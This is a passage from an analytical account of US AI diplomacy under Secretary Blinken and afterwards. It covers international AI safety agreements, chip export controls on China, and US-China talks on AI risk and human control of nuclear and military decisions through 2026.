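The Bletchley summit opened on 1 November 2023, two days after the G7 released its code. Vice President Harris represented the United States, according to Green's *Vice Presidential Pool Reports of November 2, 2023* (2023). Commerce Secretary Raimondo also spoke there and shared a stage with China's vice-minister of science and technology, according to *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks* (2023).

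Delegates from 28 countries, including China, agreed in a declaration to work together to contain potentially "catastrophic" risks from AI, Newsday (2023) reported. The European Union also endorsed it. Their agreement on the problem was notable because the G7 code had come only from democracies, but the signatories did not adopt rules for developers.

Blinken himself seems to have contributed little. In their July article, he and Raimondo had written that the United States looked forward to the summit. In September 2024 he said the meetings in Britain and South Korea had carried forward the G7's work. That gave the G7 generous credit, because the Bletchley countries were a different, larger group.

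Blinken had a more visible role in the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which governments formed at the Seoul summit in May 2024. The State and Commerce departments hosted its first meeting in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November, with Blinken and Raimondo as co-hosts. GZERO's *National safety institutes — assemble!* listed ten members: the United States, Canada, Britain, France, the EU, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Kenya. The network was meant to develop the science of testing AI, which every text in the sequence had left open. The companies had acknowledged in July 2023 that evaluating models was an unsettled area of research.

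The U.S. AI Safety Institute and the international network of such institutes no longer have "safety" in their names. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. That December the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

### Military AI and the Council of Europe treaty

The UN resolution covers only non-military AI. The State Department had addressed military uses in a separate political declaration, published in February 2023, which Blinken cited in his RSA speech. The declaration sets out good practice, such as testing military AI and keeping the ability to switch it off, but has no legal force.

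Among these agreements, only the Council of Europe's AI treaty, adopted in May 2024, binds the countries that ratify it. *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process* (Habuka and Socol de la Osa, 2025) describes the treaty's duties to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law wherever AI is developed or used, and to give people remedies when AI violates their rights. The United States signed the treaty in September 2024, but signing without ratifying did not oblige it to carry out those duties.

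### The $100 million partnership

Blinken launched the Partnership for Global Inclusivity on AI in New York on 23 September 2024 and said the government and its eight corporate partners were committing over $100 million. The details in the U.S. Department of State's *United States and Eight Companies Launch the Partnership for Global Inclusivity on AI* (2024) are less impressive.

The State Department's own share was $10 million that it "intends to provide" to widen access to AI, subject to the availability of funds, and another $23 million that it "plans to provide", working with Congress. More than half of the $23 million was for programmes that used AI to promote democracy, human and labour rights, and justice. Blinken was firmer in his speech, saying that the department and USAID, the American aid agency, "will spend" the $33 million.

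The companies listed very different kinds of contribution:

- Amazon offered $10 million in cloud credits.
- Anthropic offered up to $1 million in access to its models, and OpenAI an initial $1 million in credits.
- Google assigned $10 million to the partnership, out of much larger programmes.
- Meta promised more than $10 million over 2024 and 2025, including advertising credits.
- Nvidia promised $10 million a year in training.
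- IBM extended an existing scheme worth up to $45 million by the end of 2028.
- Microsoft cited more than $12 billion of investment in data centres, connectivity and training.

Excluding Microsoft and counting one year of Nvidia's training, these figures total about $87 million, more than half of it from IBM. The department did not publish how it calculated its headline total. If it added the figures this way, it could have passed $100 million only by including its own conditional funding.

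At least some of the corporate spending was not new. Google's representative said the company had announced its $120 million training fund "just the other day", and the department listed that fund among Google's commitments. Microsoft's data centres were a commercial investment that it would probably have made anyway. Computing credits also cost a company less than their stated value, which is based on the price it charges customers. They can still be valuable to a small developer in Kenya who could not otherwise afford the computing.

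It is hard to establish what the partnership delivered after January 2025, and these sums don't show that it delivered anything. The government's part was at risk because Trump ordered a freeze on foreign aid on his first day back in office and closed USAID that year. The companies could continue their own schemes without the State Department, but it would then be hard to say what the partnership had added.

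### Could the rules have been binding?

Nobody could enforce the company pledges, the G7 code or the UN resolution. A company that skipped its tests risked only embarrassment, and it might avoid that too because nobody audited the tests.

Defenders can reply that governments and companies agreed only because the rules were voluntary. At the UN this is very likely true. General Assembly resolutions of this kind do not bind members in any case, and it is hard to imagine a binding treaty on AI testing attracting 120 sponsors in ten days. The argument also applies well to the G7. The EU was finishing a comprehensive law, while Japan, Britain and the United States preferred narrower rules. They produced a code in under six months partly because each could apply it in its own way.

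Voluntary rules can also gain legal force later. CSIS's *Shaping Global AI Governance* argues that companies may write the G7 code into contracts, courts may consult it when deciding whether a developer was negligent, and legislators may borrow from it. The paper also found that the code already overlapped considerably with national policies in the G7. This overlap makes borrowing easier, but it also suggests that the code called for fairly little change in government policy.

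The defence is weaker for the first step. The White House had written that reducing the risks of AI would require "new laws, rules, oversight, and enforcement", and Congress passed no law to replace the commitments before Biden left office. Blinken could do little about that, but it meant he was asking other governments to build on a temporary domestic arrangement.

The need for voluntary agreement does not explain why the promises became so vague or why nobody checked them. The July commitments were also voluntary, yet they named particular dangers to test for. A company can volunteer for an independent audit as easily as for a questionnaire, and the G7 could have required an audit for inclusion on the OECD's list. Fewer companies would have joined, but their reports would have been more reliable.

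## AI in relations with China

The Biden administration restricted China's access to the most advanced chips while asking Beijing to discuss the dangers of AI. The Commerce Department wrote the chip rules, and the State Department and the White House ran the talks. Blinken therefore had to defend the chip rules while arranging the talks.

Blinken opened the State Department's Office of China Coordination, which officials called "China House", in December 2022. It replaced the old China desk and brought in specialists on technology, economics and security from other bureaus. However, the acting technology envoy led the talks on AI for the department when they began.

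### The chip controls

On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department began requiring licences to sell China advanced AI chips and much of the equipment for making them. It also restricted Americans from helping Chinese factories produce advanced chips, and extended the rules to some chips that foreign companies made with American technology. Nearly every advanced chip factory uses American tools or software, so the rules applied in Taiwan, where Nvidia has its AI chips made.

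Commerce required a licence only for chips that reached its limits on both calculating power and the speed at which a chip exchanges data with other chips. That speed matters because developers train large models on thousands of chips working together. Nvidia kept the calculating power of its A100 chip, cut the connection speed from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second, and sold the result to China as the A800. It adapted its next chip, the H100, in a similar way. The Chinese company DeepSeek later trained its V3 model on 2,048 of the adapted H100s.

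Commerce closed that gap in October 2023. It dropped the connection limit and judged chips by total computing power and by power relative to size, so that buyers could not replace one large chip with several small, dense ones. It also required licences for exports to more than 40 other countries, to stop chips reaching China through them. In December 2024 it extended the controls to high-speed memory for AI chips and blacklisted 140 companies. A week before Biden left office, Commerce issued a rule to limit chip sales to most of the world. The Trump administration withdrew the rule before companies had to comply.

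The United States needed allies to join its controls on chipmaking equipment, because China could otherwise have bought advanced machines from the Dutch company ASML or Japanese firms such as Tokyo Electron. The Netherlands and Japan agreed in January 2023 to restrict some sales, and their rules took effect that summer and autumn. The White House led the main negotiations, and the Commerce Department supplied much of the technical detail. State Department diplomats pressed the American case in foreign capitals, and the department has a vote on which foreign companies to blacklist. There is little public evidence that Blinken's diplomats, rather than the White House, changed the allies' minds.

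### Blinken's defence and Beijing's charge

Blinken supported his claim that the controls were "carefully tailored" by pointing to what China could still buy. During a visit to Beijing in April 2024, he told NPR that the Chinese company Huawei had just released a laptop with an Intel chip and was advertising it as capable of running AI, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China to launch AI dialogue ‘in the coming weeks’* (2024). He said that the vast majority of chips were still available and that a growing Chinese economy was in America's interest.

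His example was out of date within two weeks, when the Commerce Department revoked licences that had allowed Intel and Qualcomm to sell chips to Huawei for laptops and phones.

Wang Wenbin, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, called the American measures "not de-risking but risk-building". He said Washington should honour its promise not to obstruct China's progress in science and technology.

Both sides had a point. The controls covered few products, as Blinken said, but Chinese universities and other civilian buyers needed a licence for a restricted chip, just as weapons laboratories did. The Commerce Department included civilian buyers because the same chip can train a model to read X-rays or to choose targets, and an exporter can't easily find out how it is used after delivery. But Jake Sullivan had said in September 2022 that staying a couple of generations ahead in advanced chips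 was no longer enough, and that the United States had to keep as large a lead as possible. That aim meant trying to hold China back in advanced computing, even if the United States was happy for the rest of the Chinese economy to grow.

### From Woodside to Geneva

Biden and Xi agreed to hold government talks on AI risk when they met at Woodside, near San Francisco, in November 2023. On 26 April 2024, after meeting Xi in Beijing, Blinken announced that the first session would take place in the coming weeks and that each side would share its views on the risks of advanced AI.

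AI was a fairly small part of that trip. The US State Department (2024) put Chinese support for Russia's defence industry first in its account of Blinken's meeting with Foreign Minister Wang Yi, followed by Taiwan and the South China Sea. It mentioned the AI talks later, in a list of Woodside commitments that also covered narcotics and contact between the two militaries.

The delegations met in Geneva on 14 May. Seth Center, the acting technology envoy, led the American side with Tarun Chhabra, who handled technology at the White House's National Security Council. Yang Tao, head of the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese side. Geopolitechs, a newsletter that translated the ministry's account, listed officials from five other Chinese bodies, including the internet regulator and the ministries for science and industry. The Commerce Department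 also sent officials, so the Chinese could complain directly to the people who wrote the controls. Neither country's defence ministry was on the list.

The choice of delegation leaders suggests that the two governments wanted different things from the meeting. The United States chose technology officials, while China chose the diplomat in charge of its relations with the United States.

*In first AI dialogue, US cites 'misuse' of AI by China*, by Keaten and Chan of the Associated Press, reports that American officials in Geneva raised "the misuse of AI" by China and others, and that the Chinese protested against American restrictions. China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024) adds that the Chinese delegates sought to reverse the limits on technology transfers and proposed joint research projects. They also wanted the United Nations to lead on AI rules,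 while the Americans had put most of their effort into the G7, which China does not belong to.

CGTN's *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024) reports that the two countries acknowledged AI's opportunities and risks and reaffirmed what their presidents had agreed at Woodside. They reached no new agreement and issued no joint statement.

Neither government had promised more from the Geneva meeting, and a first meeting can be useful if officials only learn how the other side sees a problem. In June, Nathaniel Fick, the top U.S. cyber diplomat, suggested that the two countries could exchange information on how they align frontier AI systems with human values, which would have been a more technical conversation than the one in Geneva. Chinese officials said in August that a second round would follow at a suitable time, but it does not appear to have taken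 place before Biden left office. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) wrote in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* that the Geneva meeting had stalled, and advised both governments to pair senior officials with technical experts next time.

### The Lima statement

Diplomacy did produce a result on one narrower subject, human control of nuclear weapons. The United States had committed to maintaining such control in 2022, and in May 2024 a State Department official urged China to do the same. In *Parsing the Inaugural China-US AI Talks* (2024), a commentary for the Singapore research institute RSIS, Manoj Harjani argued that future talks should give this issue priority. China had an estimated 500 nuclear warheads at the start of 2024, up from 410 a year earlier.

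Biden and Xi met in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024 and affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. A month later Blinken and China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, repeated the commitment at the Security Council. Fu added that the presidents had stressed a "prudent and responsible attitude" to military AI.

The statement is not legally binding. The presidents did not sign a treaty, agree on inspections or set penalties. Inspections would be extremely difficult because neither country would want the other to examine the software in its nuclear command system.

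The Lima statement also covers only the final decision to use nuclear weapons. Suppose an AI system reports an incoming attack, rates the report as reliable and recommends a response, and a president has a few minutes to approve it. The president's approval would be consistent with the statement because a human made the decision, but the system may have determined the outcome. Errors in warning and analysis are arguably a more likely danger than a launch ordered by a computer, since no nuclear power has shown much interest in allowing one.

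The statement was still useful. The United States already followed the principle, and now China's president had publicly accepted it too, six months after the State Department had asked. Later leaders would have to explain themselves if they dropped the principle, and negotiators could build on the statement.

### China's own UN resolution

The two governments were also competing for the support of poorer countries while they talked to each other. On 1 July 2024, the General Assembly adopted resolution 78/311, which China had introduced, on "capacity-building". The term means helping developing countries acquire the skills, computing and institutions they need to use AI. Russia said it had helped draft the text as part of a group China brought together.

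The United States joined the consensus on the resolution, which Blinken later told the Security Council underscored a shared aim of closing the digital divide and making AI's benefits more accessible. It probably had tactical reasons as well. Washington's own resolution, 78/265, had called for much the same help in March, and China had not opposed it. Voting against the nonbinding text would have lost the United States goodwill among the governments Blinken was trying to win over, for no practical gain.

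The rivalry continued after the consensus. The United States and Morocco then set up a UN "group of friends" on AI for development, and China and Zambia set up another on AI capacity-building, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a briefing by the independent group Security Council Report.

### The Security Council meeting

Blinken chaired the Security Council's meeting on AI on 19 December 2024 because the United States held the presidency that month. After listing the risks and the American initiatives, he asked the Council's members to use their collective power to "help set, update and eventually enforce international norms on AI".

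The UN Security Council can impose sanctions and make decisions that bind every UN member, but China and Russia can veto them. The Council's verbatim record shows that both were far from agreeing with Blinken.

Fu said that a handful of countries should not determine how the world governs AI, and that China opposed "small cliques that target certain countries". He also condemned "small enclaves with high walls", plainly a reference to "small yard, high fence". China wanted the United Nations to be the main channel for AI governance, so Fu was objecting to rules that Washington and its allies had written first and then brought to everyone else, not to UN action itself. That fairly describes how the company pledges reached the G7 and the General Assembly.

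Russia's ambassador, Vasily Nebenzia, rejected the premise of the meeting, saying that AI was a global issue and it would be wrong to limit the discussion to the Council. He argued that military questions belonged with the UN's group of governmental experts on autonomous weapons, and that it was too early to discuss rules for responsible behaviour. He also accused the United States of exempting itself from the rules it wrote for others. He said the Commerce Department had blacklisted four Russian technology companies eight days earlier, although the American resolution called for a "non-discriminatory business environment".

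The charge of inconsistency has some merit, but Nebenzia chose a poor example. One of the four companies was NtechLab, whose facial recognition technology Moscow police have used to detain protesters. His preferred forum was also unpromising. The experts had discussed autonomous weapons for about a decade, and Nebenzia conceded that they had not agreed on basic terminology. They work by consensus, so Russia could block any result.

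That autumn, a General Assembly committee had approved a resolution on military AI by 165 votes to two, with six abstentions. China voted for it, while Russia was the only member of the Security Council to vote against it.

Some other speakers wanted firmer rules than Blinken offered. Secretary-General António Guterres called again for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, and Algeria asked for a binding framework to prevent the misuse of military AI. Slovenia's ambassador cited reports that AI was being used to identify targets in Gaza. Blinken pointed to the State Department's voluntary declaration on military AI, which China had declined to sign. He did not reply to Fu or Nebenzia, and the meeting ended without a decision.

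### Talks and controls since 2025

Official talks on AI did not resume until the second year of Trump's presidency. Trump and Xi agreed to them at a summit in Beijing in May 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent discussed AI and trade with Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September. The State Department and the White House had led the American delegation under Biden, but the Treasury Secretary has become the main American voice on the subject under Trump.

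Xi then visited Washington, where the two governments agreed to set up a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. The White House said both sides would call the technology "super intelligence", but Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) still called it artificial intelligence. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each government would tell the other.

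On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). It is unclear whether the dialogue session that both governments had promised for that month took place.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". If both governments stand by that wording, it goes well beyond the Lima agreement, which concerned only nuclear weapons. But Udinmwen (2026) observed in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how it would work. Depending on how the governments interpret "major" and "involved", the agreement could require very little.

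The chip controls have loosened in one respect and tightened in another. Shortly before the May summit, Washington cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 Nvidia H200 chips each, The Next Web reported. The 2023 limits had covered the H200. None had shipped by the end of the summit, and Trump said China had not agreed to the purchases because it wanted to develop its own chips. In November Bessent described a "paucity of orders", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He said the H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy.

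On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, Commerce also restricted advanced chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. Biden's controls had mostly covered chip sales rather than rented computing power.

### Did the controls damage the talks?

Critics could argue that Washington undermined its own diplomacy, since China had little reason to confide in a government that was trying to slow its progress. Defenders could answer that the controls gave China a reason to talk. The dates help test both arguments, because Washington kept issuing new restrictions close to the meetings.

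| Meeting | New American restriction |
|---|---|
| Woodside, November 2023 | Tighter chip limits, four weeks before |
| Geneva, May 2024 | Huawei licences revoked, one week before |
| Lima, November 2024 | Memory controls and 140 blacklisted companies, two weeks after |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Limits on overseas data centres, three days before |

China attended all four meetings, and Fu reaffirmed the Lima statement after the December 2024 restrictions, so the controls did not make talks impossible. But they took up time in Geneva, and they may have discouraged China from arranging a second session or sharing anything sensitive. No one knows how the talks would have gone without the controls. The approaching American election and the mismatch between the delegations may have mattered as much.

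The case that the controls gave Washington leverage is weaker. China wanted relief from them in 2024, but Washington gained little leverage because it was unwilling to bargain over them. Blinken presented the controls as a matter of national security.

Trump offered a concession, but China was slow to take it. MLex, a regulatory news service, suggested that chip controls were left off the May summit agenda partly because Beijing felt less urgency about winning relief as it pursued self-sufficiency. Chinese commentators quoted by Asia Times (2026) thought further curbs would only speed up that effort. Bessent believes China's chip industry is "probably many years behind", in which case better American chips should still be attractive. Either way, China agreed to the new dialogue without first getting the controls lifted.

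MacCarthy and Schonander want the two governments to keep export controls out of the AI talks and to exchange technical practices on shared problems such as cyberattacks and unreliable systems. In 2024, excluding export controls would have meant asking China to drop its main complaint. This looks more feasible in 2026, when both governments have more powerful models to worry about and China seems less eager for American chips.
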